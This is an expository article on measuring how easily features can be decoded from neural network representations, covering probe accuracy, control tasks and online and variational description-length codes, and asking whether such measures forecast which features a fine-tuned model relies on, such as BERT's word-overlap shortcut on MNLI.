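# Measuring how easily a feature can be read from a neural network, and which measure best forecasts its use

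## Features, probes and the reliance to be forecast

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, which usually carry far more information than any single task needs. When engineers train the network further on a new task, several properties of the input may predict the correct answers in the new examples almost equally well, and the finished model may rely on one of them and ignore the others. Researchers have tried to forecast which one it will use by measuring, before this training, how easily a classifier can read each property from the network's internal numbers. Different measures of this ease sometimes rank the properties differently.

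### A network that carries one property and follows another

The problem is easiest to see in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). MNLI, a standard training set for this task, contains 392,702 sentence pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI were answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. They wrote templates that generate pairs where this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors".

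One of the models tested was BERT, a pretrained language model then among the strongest available. It scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On the new pairs with complete word overlap, it was right 95% of the time when the premise entailed the hypothesis and 16% of the time when it did not. Guessing would give 50%. On pairs that only swapped subject and object, it scored 0%.

Pretrained BERT had information about who did what to whom. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) froze the same pretrained model and trained a small classifier to label these roles from its internal vectors. In "Mary pushed John", for example, Mary is the pusher. The classifier reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) of 91.3 over all roles and 93.6 on the core ones. A version that received only BERT's context-free word vectors reached 75.4, so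 roughly 16 points came from what BERT computes about the sentence as a whole. These figures describe BERT before its training on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues thought that training on this much smaller corpus was unlikely to have erased the information, but they did not measure this.

The researchers attributed BERT's reliance on the word-overlap shortcut mostly to its training data. MNLI contains 2,158 pairs that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them by learning a separate shortcut about negation. When the researchers added 30,000 pairs built from their own templates, equal to about 8% of the original training set, BERT's accuracy on every part of the new test rose to 100%. Some of that gain came from matching templates, since BERT still scored 0% on entailed passive sentences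 when the added data left them out. Even so, the same architecture could clearly do much better once the shortcut no longer worked well in training.

### Terms

A representation is the vector of activations that a layer of a network computes for an input. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the representation of input *x* at layer *l* as *f*ₗ(*x*). A feature is a yes-or-no property of the input, such as "contains a negation" or "is written in Spanish". A probe is a classifier *g* that learns to predict a feature from *f*ₗ(*x*). The small network that Tenney and colleagues placed on top of BERT is an example.

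Probes vary in flexibility. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, while a small neural network can combine them in more complicated ways. Some researchers go further and retrain the whole network to predict the feature. As Belinkov points out, a probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network and the data it was trained on, so the score never measures the representation alone.

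Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained network on a specific task, such as training BERT on MNLI. The target feature is the one that determines the correct label, which in MNLI is whether the premise entails the hypothesis. A spurious feature, such as word overlap between the premise and hypothesis, correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Reliance is the degree to which the trained model's outputs follow a given feature.

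### The grid that reveals reliance

Two binary features divide all inputs into four cells. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) uses this division to set up the forecasting problem. The division applies to the word-overlap case as follows.

| Cell | Example (premise / hypothesis) | Answer if the model follows the target feature | Answer if it follows the spurious feature |
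|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | The lawyer was advised by the actor / The actor advised the lawyer | Entailment | Entailment |
| Target only | The senator danced / A politician danced | Entailment | No entailment |
| Spurious only | The doctors visited the lawyer / The lawyer visited the doctors | No entailment | Entailment |
| Neither | The senator danced / The tourists resigned | No entailment | No entailment |

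The two rules give the same answer in the "both" and "neither" cells, so testing there cannot distinguish them. Suppose a test set has 480 inputs with both features, 480 with neither and 40 with only the spurious feature. A model that always follows the spurious feature is 96% accurate overall, even though its error rate on the 40 spurious-only inputs is 100%. Lovering and colleagues therefore report error separately for each cell and treat error in the spurious-only cell as the sign of reliance on the spurious feature.

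The error rate on spurious-only inputs has to be compared with the error rate on "neither" inputs, because a model that answered "entailment" to everything would fail both. A model is responding to the spurious feature only if it gets the "neither" inputs right and the spurious-only inputs wrong.

The training data fall into the same grid. The counterexample rate is the share of training examples that lie in the spurious-only cell: two such examples among ten give a rate of 0.2. For MNLI, 261 among 392,702 give about 0.0007, or 0.07%. (The same 261 pairs make up about 11% of the pairs with complete word overlap, which is the figure more often quoted.)

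The word-overlap case motivates the grid but doesn't fit it exactly. Lovering and colleagues assume that the target feature never occurs alone in training, but only 0.6% of MNLI pairs have complete overlap, while roughly a third of all pairs are entailed, so most entailed pairs must fall in the target-only cell. A model that predicted entailment only when overlap was complete would have got these pairs wrong. BERT was therefore presumably using a looser rule, with complete overlap as one strong cue among several. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by constructing the data, so the experimenter knows which features it contains and how often they occur separately.

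### Presence, ease and use

Researchers have often used probe results to answer three different questions: whether a representation contains a feature, how easily a learner can extract it, and whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

The weakest claim about a feature is that it is present in a network's representation. In information theory, presence is measured by how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the feature. Belinkov reports that some researchers have therefore argued that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate. A network may contain a lot of information that its task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders on inference pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe on their simplest encoder still recovered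 tense with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the researchers trained the encoder on MNLI from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy on tense fell from about 84% to 60%.

Some features are easier to read from a representation than others. Lovering and colleagues give the example of two features of a sentence, that it contains the word "dog" and that "dog" is the subject of the verb "run". A probe may eventually predict both with high accuracy, but it will need more examples or a more complex design for the second. Extractability is how easily a learner can come to predict a feature from a representation, and each measure compared in the literature defines it precisely in a different way.

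A probe score cannot show whether a network uses a feature. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) instead erased a property from the representation and checked whether the model's behaviour changed, and found that high probe performance did not mean that the model was using the property. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found the same in very small networks that predict closing brackets in nested sequences. On the harder versions of the task, probes recovered the number of currently open brackets with a correlation of 0.67, yet deleting the directions that the probe had found did not reduce the network's accuracy. Blocking one attention link, from a closing bracket to its matching opener, cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a randomly chosen link. The network may still make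 some use of the deleted directions, since other interventions by the same researchers indicate that they help determine where it attends.

A feature can also affect a model's output at positions where a probe reads it poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts objects. They copied activations from its processing of a picture with two objects into its processing of a picture with one. In the middle layers, copying the activations at a single object's position changed the answer from one to two, although a linear probe could recover the count from such positions only poorly. In the last layers, the probe's accuracy passed 90%, but the copying had no effect. This was one model on simple synthetic images, but *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between decoding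 and control in Qwen3 14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. A linear map often recovered which category a concept belongs to, but the directions it identified only weakly controlled the words the model predicted.

These experiments all test whether a network uses a feature at the time of probing, whereas a forecast is about use after fine-tuning has changed the weights. Fine-tuning may make a model rely on a feature that it did not use when pretrained, so the dissociations above do not refute the idea that ease predicts later reliance. They do show that a probe score cannot replace a measurement of reliance.

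### The forecasting problem

Stated exactly, the problem begins with a pretrained network, a measure of extractability, a probe family and a set of target–spurious feature pairs. Before any fine-tuning, the researcher measures the extractability of both features in each pair and ranks the pairs by relative extractability, meaning the extractability of the target compared with that of its rival, as a ratio or a difference. The researcher then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network for each pair, on data in which the two features mostly occur together, and measures reliance on inputs where they disagree. The forecast succeeds to the extent that the ranking made beforehand matches the ranking by reliance. (A simpler version ranks single features and asks which of any two will win when they compete.)

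The comparison must also account for the training data. A model that sees many counterexamples may stop using even a very easy spurious feature, so a fair test either holds the counterexample rate constant across pairs or measures how many counterexamples the model needs before it follows the target feature. Using twenty pairs of features in English sentences, Lovering and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the easier the target is to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the model needs.

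Agreement between two rankings is usually measured with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of raw values. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. With *n* items, no ties, and *d* the difference between an item's two ranks, ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), so four features that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by extractability and 2, 1, 3, 4 by reliance give 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The sign depends on what a study ranks. If easier targets need fewer counterexamples, a good forecast gives a strongly negative ρ.

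A working forecast would help anyone who trains an AI system on examples of a concept, because the system may instead learn something that correlates with the concept. If every example of sycophancy in a training set involves a user who is seeking validation, a classifier may learn to detect such users and then miss sycophancy towards everyone else. A developer who knew beforehand which feature the network was more likely to learn would know where to focus their work on counterexamples.

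Four measures of extractability could forecast how much a network relies on a feature. Probe accuracy is the share of held-out inputs for which a trained probe gives the right value of the feature, so it reflects only the probe's final performance. Description length is the number of bits needed to send the feature's labels to someone who already has the representations, including any bits needed to convey the model that predicts the labels. Learning speed is how fast a probe improves with more examples or training steps, commonly summarised as the area under its learning curve. Bayesian evidence is the probability that a probe family gives to the observed labels, averaged over all the weights the probe might have, in proportion to how plausible each setting was before the labels were seen.

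## Probe accuracy

To measure probe accuracy, a researcher freezes the network's weights, records its representation of each labelled input, trains a probe on most of these representations and counts how often it is right on the rest. If the probe is right about the target feature on 920 of 1,000 held-out inputs and about the spurious feature on 970, relative extractability is 0.92 − 0.97 = −0.05. The forecast is then that the fine-tuned network will rely on the spurious feature.

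The two features must vary independently in the probe's data. If they agree on 96% of the inputs, a probe for the target can score 96% by reading only the rival feature. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports this kind of failure in image models. When texture predicted the label early in training, models scored well on matched test images but often failed when texture and label conflicted. Checks on frozen representations showed the same pattern. Drawing the probe's inputs equally from all four cells of the grid removes the problem.

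Researchers still disagree about how complex a probe should be. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) therefore reports both linear and small-network probes and treats their accuracy only as evidence that a property can be decoded.

There is a plausible argument that accuracy should also forecast reliance, but it depends on three assumptions that can each fail. Fine-tuning a classifier usually starts by attaching a new output layer to the pretrained network. If a linear probe can read a feature, the new layer can use it almost at once, while a less accessible feature requires changes to the layers below. Once the accessible feature accounts for most of the training labels, little error remains to drive those changes. The assumptions are that accuracy reflects the representation and not the probe's own learning, that differences in accuracy reflect differences in how easily features can be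 read, and that this ease determines which feature the network relies on after training.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe with enough data may learn the task itself, so its accuracy would be weak evidence about the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They probed ELMo, an early pretrained language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences. They then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

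Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang used default settings for the first two probes below, and shrank the hidden layer of the third to make it more selective:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
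| Neural network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large network may have relied far more on memorisation to reach its score. Accuracy and selectivity also favoured different layers of ELMo. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there use it as a shortcut to the part of speech.

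*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look little like natural language, because the best model for one is a pure memoriser. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a language model through prompts. The method scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison. The researchers' other experiments suggested the opposite. They questioned the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone, because a probe that could learn the control task by itself should be able to learn it from any representation. Selectivity is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a check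 on probe accuracy.

Selectivity can help a researcher choose a probe or a layer, but it is of limited use for forecasting reliance. Suppose two binary features are equally common and a researcher measures both with the same probe on the same representation. The control task is then the same for both, so the features differ in selectivity by exactly as much as they differ in accuracy, and their ranking does not change. If control accuracy is 0.60, the features in the opening example have selectivities of 0.32 and 0.37, and the difference is still −0.05.

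### High scores from untrained networks

Probes can also score well on untrained networks. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from a recurrent network with random weights. The probes were 93.8% accurate, compared with 97.0% for the best trained network and 89.9% for a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. With only 1% of the probe's training data, accuracy on the untrained network fell to about 75%, below the rule's new accuracy of 82%, while accuracy on the best trained network was still 94.8%.

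Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes, when given plenty of data, were memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. In support of this, they found that probes could identify a word's neighbours more accurately from the untrained network than from any trained one.

The same problem affects current language models. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight models text descriptions of engineering sketches and probed for whether each sketch had too few geometric constraints, too many or the right number. Probes on the pretrained models reached F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.74 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but probes on copies with random weights reached 0.68 to 0.69. Pretraining added much more, 0.17 to 0.22, for relations between two parts of a sketch, such as "parallel" or "tangent".

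These results show that high accuracy is poor evidence of what a network learned in pretraining. They are less of a problem for forecasting a feature's use, because fine-tuning can exploit whatever the network computes, whether or not it comes from pretraining. But if a probe needed tens of thousands of examples to reach 94% by memorising, its accuracy is little help in predicting what the network would learn from a small fine-tuning set.

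### The ceiling

Suppose probes reach 99% accuracy on both the target and the spurious feature, but one probe needed ten training examples and the other ten thousand. The features have the same probe accuracy, although a model will probably learn to use the one that needed ten examples much sooner during fine-tuning.

Small differences between high accuracies are also hard to measure. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the standard error of an accuracy of 99% is √(0.99 × 0.01 / 1,000), or about 0.3 percentage points, so scores of 98.7% and 99.2% could easily differ by chance. Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. A probe that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 scores the same as one that gives it 0.99. Finally, accuracy doesn't show how prominent a feature is. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe may succeed whether the feature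 accounts for most of the variation in the representation or only part of it.

Zhang and Bowman's experiment shows that a ceiling on accuracy can hide large differences between networks. The trained and untrained networks were about 3 points apart with all the data and about 20 points apart with 1% of it. Researchers can train probes on less data, though the ranking may then depend on how much they choose, or they can replace accuracy with description length. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), using description length also avoids the need to tune probes with control tasks.

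### Images with redundant features

The best evidence that probe accuracy forecasts a feature's use comes from features that probes decoded with well below maximum accuracy. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of objects with ten possible shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They first trained linear probes on two image networks with random weights, AlexNet and ResNet-50. In both, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. The probe decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

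They then trained the networks on 4,900 images in which two features predicted the label equally well. Each shape had its own colour in one version of the images and its own texture in the other. After training, colour was much easier to decode than shape in the first version, and shape was easier than texture in the second. The order was the same in the untrained networks. In AlexNet, shape was harder to decode from the last convolutional layer after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

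This test has only two pairs of features, so random guessing would forecast both correctly one time in four. It also used decodability after training as its outcome, rather than the network's answers on images where the features disagreed.

Hermann and Lampinen measured reliance in a simpler experiment. Each input was a string of 32 binary digits. The first 16 carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the last 16 carried a hard one that required exclusive-or (XOR), which no linear layer can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The researchers varied how often the easy feature matched it, trained a small network on 256 examples, and tested its use of each feature on data where the other was uninformative. Even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard one. Linear probes on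 the untrained network had also read the easy feature more accurately. Here ease outweighed a ten-point disadvantage in reliability, but the researchers had made the difference in ease very large, and it would be harder to forecast which feature a network would use if the two were closer in ease.

Pretraining can change which of two features is more available to a network, and the network's reliance may change with it. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), researchers trained ResNet-18, a smaller image network, to tell dogs from cats in data that also contained a shortcut. The network depended more on the shortcut when it started from random weights, and more on the animal when it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes dogs and cats. In both cases, the label it depended on more also scored higher on a measure of how available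 each label was to the network. That measure was not probe accuracy, and the researchers tracked it during training, so the result was not a forecast.

### RoBERTa's late preference for grammar

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, found a case where probe accuracy barely predicted which features a model would rely on. They pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, a language model with BERT's design and a better training procedure: three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also included the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion words.

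The researchers chose four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the" or is in title case. In control experiments, they fine-tuned each model to detect one feature at a time and tested it on sentences built from new templates. Most models scored near the maximum on most features, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words detected two of the linguistic features poorly. The researchers excluded a model's results for any feature it had failed to learn in the controls.

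They then paired each linguistic feature with each surface feature, which gave 20 tasks. In each task, both features predicted the label perfectly in the training data but disagreed in the test data. They scored each model with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature, −1 if it always follows the surface feature and 0 if it favours neither. Only the public RoBERTa showed a fairly consistent linguistic preference, and even it followed the surface feature much of the time. The other models mostly followed surface features.

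With further pretraining, the smaller models needed fewer corrective examples to favour the linguistic feature. The researchers replaced some of the training data with examples where the features conflicted. Models pretrained on 1 billion words began to favour the linguistic feature when these examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data, while those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%. Models pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched.

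Warstadt and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa learns to represent linguistic features early and learns that they matter much later. Another explanation is that the features kept getting easier to extract throughout pretraining, but the control scores were too close to the maximum to show it. The surface features point to the same weakness in the measure. Models detected both sentence length and title case almost perfectly, yet most preferred the linguistic feature to sentence length even without corrective examples, while they strongly preferred title case to the linguistic features. Accuracy could not have forecast this difference. Whether a finer measure of ease could have done so is a separate question, which these experiments leave open. (The control experiments also retrained the whole network, so frozen probes might have left more room between the features.)

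The two sets of results are compatible. Accuracy differed clearly between Hermann and Lampinen's features, and the models relied on the more decodable one. Most of Warstadt and colleagues' features had similar scores near the maximum, so accuracy gave little basis for ranking them.

### Forecasts of task performance

Other researchers have asked whether probe accuracy predicts how well a model will perform a task. Task performance is a different outcome from reliance on a feature. BERT, for example, scored 84% on MNLI while using the word-overlap shortcut.

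*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) studies 25 language models, consisting of five pretrained models and copies of four of them that the researchers damaged by training them on scrambled text. The researchers probed all 12 layers of each model for seven properties, such as tense and the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree. They used linear regression on the probe scores to predict each model's accuracy after fine-tuning on six language tasks. Using the three best probe scores for each task made the prediction error between 42% and 81% lower than using random numbers.

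Some of this gain probably comes from the search for the best combination of scores. Seven properties and 12 layers give 84 probe scores, and there are 95,284 ways to choose three of them. The researchers picked the best combination for each task using only 25 models, and the chosen scores differed from task to task. More accurate probes were not always more useful. Using the same small neural network as the probe throughout reduced the error by 70% on average, compared with 67% when the researchers picked the most accurate type of probe each time.

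In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found that probes had much less predictive power in 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover the grammatical tree of a sentence, and compared the probes' scores with how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Across models, the main probe's scores explained about 5% of the variation in this behaviour, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between words such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to showed a significant relationship. A control probe trained on word meanings unrelated to syntax predicted performance on irregular word forms.

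That control addresses a problem with comparisons between models. A generally better model may have both more readable representations and better task scores, even if the task doesn't involve the probed property. The damaged copies in the 2022 experiment may have strengthened this correlation, since damage can lower both probe accuracy and task scores. Forecasting which of two features a model relies on avoids part of this problem, because the comparison is within one model.

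### Probes and behaviour in recent language models

Liang and colleagues compared probe accuracy with model behaviour on engineering sketches, before and after fine-tuning. Linear probes identified the relation between two parts of a sketch with F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.73, where guessing among the eight possible answers would give about 0.13. When asked to name the relation, the same models scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Correcting for the models' bias towards certain answers narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly reports that removing features used only by a probe left model behaviour unchanged.

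Probe accuracy only weakly predicted which models would answer well. In Liang and colleagues' data on eight models, the Spearman correlation between probe score and answering score is about 0.54, too low to rule out chance with so few models. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B both had probe scores of about 0.71, but scored 0.03 and 0.26 when they had to answer.

The researchers then fine-tuned three of the models on 400 labelled pairs. Their scores rose from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70, slightly above the 0.61–0.63 that probes on the frozen models reached with the same pairs. The probe scores therefore predicted these models' performance after fine-tuning much better than their performance before it. But the experiment did not include a spurious feature that competed with the geometric relation, so it did not test which of two readable features a model would rely on after fine-tuning.

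## Description length: the online code and the variational code

Description length is the number of bits needed to send a feature's labels. It reflects how well a probe finally predicts the feature, and also how many examples the probe needs to learn it or how precisely the probe's weights must be tuned. Researchers usually calculate it with either the online code or the variational code.

### Why prediction is compression

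If a sender and a receiver agree beforehand on the probability of each value of a label, the sender can use short codewords for probable values and long ones for improbable values. The ideal length for a value with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits. If the probe gives the true label a probability of 0.5, encoding that label takes 1 bit. At 0.99 it takes 0.014 bits, and at 0.01 it takes 6.6 bits, so confident mistakes need long codewords. A correct answer at 0.51 takes almost 70 times as many bits as one at 0.99.

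For *n* labels, the costs add up:

*L* = −Σ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the representation of input *i* and *y*ᵢ is its label. The sum is the cross-entropy loss, which classifiers are normally trained to minimise, so training a probe amounts to looking for a shorter code. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out that a real code can encode a whole dataset's labels to within one bit of this total. Nobody has to build the code, because only its length matters.

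In the standard set-up, the sender and the receiver both have all the representations, but only the sender has the labels. The simplest code, the uniform code, ignores the representations and gives each of *K* possible values the probability 1/*K*. It uses *n* log₂ *K* bits, or 1,000 bits for 1,000 binary labels, and serves as the baseline. A feature that holds for only one input in ten could be sent in about 0.47 bits per label simply because it is rare, so features can be compared fairly only if they are about equally common.

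On average, no code can be shorter than the uncertainty about the labels that remains once the representations are known. The information about the labels in the representations therefore limits how much they can shorten the code.

A good probe would get close to that limit, but the receiver does not have the probe. Sending a million weights at 32 bits each would take 32 million bits. Blier and Ollivier calculate that this is about 200 times as many bits as it takes to send the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, without a model.

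Leaving the model out of the total would not work either. A large network can fit random labels perfectly, so the labels would seem to take almost no bits to send. But there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of *n* binary labels and far fewer short messages, so no code can shorten more than about one sequence in a thousand by more than ten bits. The weights hold the information that seems to have been saved, so the total has to include the bits needed to send them.

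### The online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, its training procedure, a random seed and a series of block ends *t*₁ < *t*₂ < … < *t*ₘ = *n*. They then proceed as follows:

1. The sender transmits the first *t*₁ labels with the uniform code.
2. Both parties train a probe on those labels. They use the same seed, so they get identical probes.
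3. The sender encodes the next block using the probabilities from this probe, and the receiver decodes it using the same probabilities.
4. Both parties train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and return to step 3 until no labels remain.

The total length is

*L*(online) = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ labels, and the sum covers every label *j* after the first block, each predicted by the latest probe trained before its block. No probe ever predicts a label that it has already seen, so memorising earlier labels helps only if it improves predictions of later ones.

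As an example, take two binary features, A and B, with 1,000 labels each and block ends at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000.

| Labels | Feature A, bits per label | Feature A, total | Feature B, bits per label | Feature B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 | 60 |
| All | | 250 | | 395 |

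The first block takes the same number of bits for both features because no probe exists yet. Once the probes have trained on 400 labels, they predict A and B equally well, and their accuracy could easily be identical. The whole difference of 145 bits comes from the two middle blocks, where the probe for A was already useful and the probe for B was barely better than guessing. Researchers often report compression, which is the uniform code's length divided by the measured length. It is 4.0 for A and 2.5 for B.

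The total code length depends on some arbitrary choices, such as where the blocks end and how the examples are ordered. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data, roughly doubling each time. This keeps the number of probes small and shows early learning in detail. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that shuffling the examples adds random variation without changing the expected total. They recommend using the same order, or averaging over several orders, when comparing code lengths.

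### Splitting the total into data cost and model cost

Suppose the final probes for A and B, trained on all 1,000 labels, both have a loss of 0.1 bits per label. Sending either set of labels to someone who already had the right probe would take 100 bits, which is the data cost. The remaining 150 bits for A and 295 bits for B are the model cost, the extra bits needed because the receiver starts without the probe. Blier and Ollivier interpret the model cost as the amount of information the trained weights contain about the data.

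The interpretation is intuitive, but the online code encodes only labels, not weights, so the subtraction doesn't provide a way to compress and decompress the model. *Requential Coding* (2026) therefore describes it as a non-rigorous estimate of the model's compressed size. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same estimate, the area under the loss curve and above the final loss, and also warns that it is not rigorous.

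Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) made the connection more precise in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proving that, on average, the model cost is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. In their proof, this length depends on how often training would produce those weights from the same inputs with different labels. The proof requires the final model to fit its training labels well without the weights becoming almost a record of those exact labels, so it can fail for a model that underfits or mostly memorises.

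The researchers could not check this condition directly, so they tested whether the model cost behaves like a measure of complexity. Across 540 image networks trained on CIFAR-10, the model cost correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, three of 99 networks had a negative model cost, and all three were severely underfitted.

The final loss can also be measured on either the training data or new data. Yang and colleagues use the training loss, whereas Donoway and colleagues use the test loss and call the result excess description length. The choice matters most when a probe memorises. With 1,000 random binary labels, the online code takes at least about 1,000 bits. If the probe ends up memorising all the labels, its training loss is near zero, so the first method assigns about 1,000 bits to the model. If the probe learns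 to answer 50–50, its test loss is 1 bit per label, so the second method assigns close to zero bits to the model. The second method is closer to what a researcher wants to know about a feature, because it counts only what helps with new inputs rather than everything the weights have absorbed.

The two features in the example have the same final loss, so their total codelengths and their model codelengths both differ by 145 bits. The ratio between the features is 1.6 for total codelengths but almost 2 for model codelengths, so a study that defines relative extractability as a ratio must specify which codelength it uses.

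### The variational code

Unlike the online code, the variational code sends the weights, but only as precisely as the task requires. Suppose a weight can take any of 1,024 equally likely values, so specifying one takes 10 bits. If 256 of these values predict the labels equally well, the sender can use the choice among them to convey 8 bits of some other message. The receiver recovers those 8 bits after decoding, so the weight itself accounts for only 2 of the 10 bits. If only one value works, the sender has no choice and the weight takes all 10 bits. Information theorists call this the bits-back argument, and it explains why uncertain weights take fewer bits to send.

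In general, the sender and receiver agree on a prior *α*, a probability distribution over the probe's weights *θ* before anyone has seen the labels. The sender then finds a second distribution *β*, which describes the weights that work well for these labels. The length is

*L*(variational) = KL(*β* ‖ *α*) + E[−Σ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *θ*)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe's weights. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *β* from the prior *α*, which is the average of log₂(*β*(*θ*)/*α*(*θ*)) over weights *θ* drawn from *β*. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels, averaged over the same draws. Training the probe minimises the sum of the two terms, so it makes a weight more precise only when this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the weights.

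A common choice is to make both distributions Gaussian and to treat the weights as independent. If a weight has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*, and *β* has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the weight costs

log₂(*s*/*σ*) + (*σ*² + *μ*² − *s*²) / (2*s*² ln 2) bits.

With *s* = 1 and *μ* = 0.5, encoding a weight takes 1.5 bits if it only has to be accurate to within about 0.25, and 6.1 bits if it has to be accurate to within about 0.01. A weight whose distribution stays at the prior adds no bits, so a large probe can still have a short code if it needs only a few of its weights.

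A feature is easy to extract under the variational code if many different settings of the probe's weights predict it well, and under the online code if a probe can learn it from few examples. Voita and Titov argue that both properties reflect the strength of the regularity linking the representations to the labels. The online code only requires training an ordinary probe several times, while the variational code needs a special type of probe and a different loss function.

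### Part-of-speech tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes by comparing real part-of-speech tagging with a control task that gives each word a random but fixed tag, as Hewitt and Liang had done to measure selectivity. They used ELMo representations and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Sending the 950,028 training labels with the uniform code would take about 5,200 kilobits.

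| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Online code, real / control (kilobits) | Variational code, real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0, which contains context-free word vectors, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real one, but both codes were much shorter for the real task. The variational probes help explain why. Their training removes units that add more to the code length than they save. It left 33 units in the first hidden layer and 49 in the second for the real task, compared with 214 and 137 for the control task. The probe could predict the control task's random tags well, but it needed a much more complicated rule.

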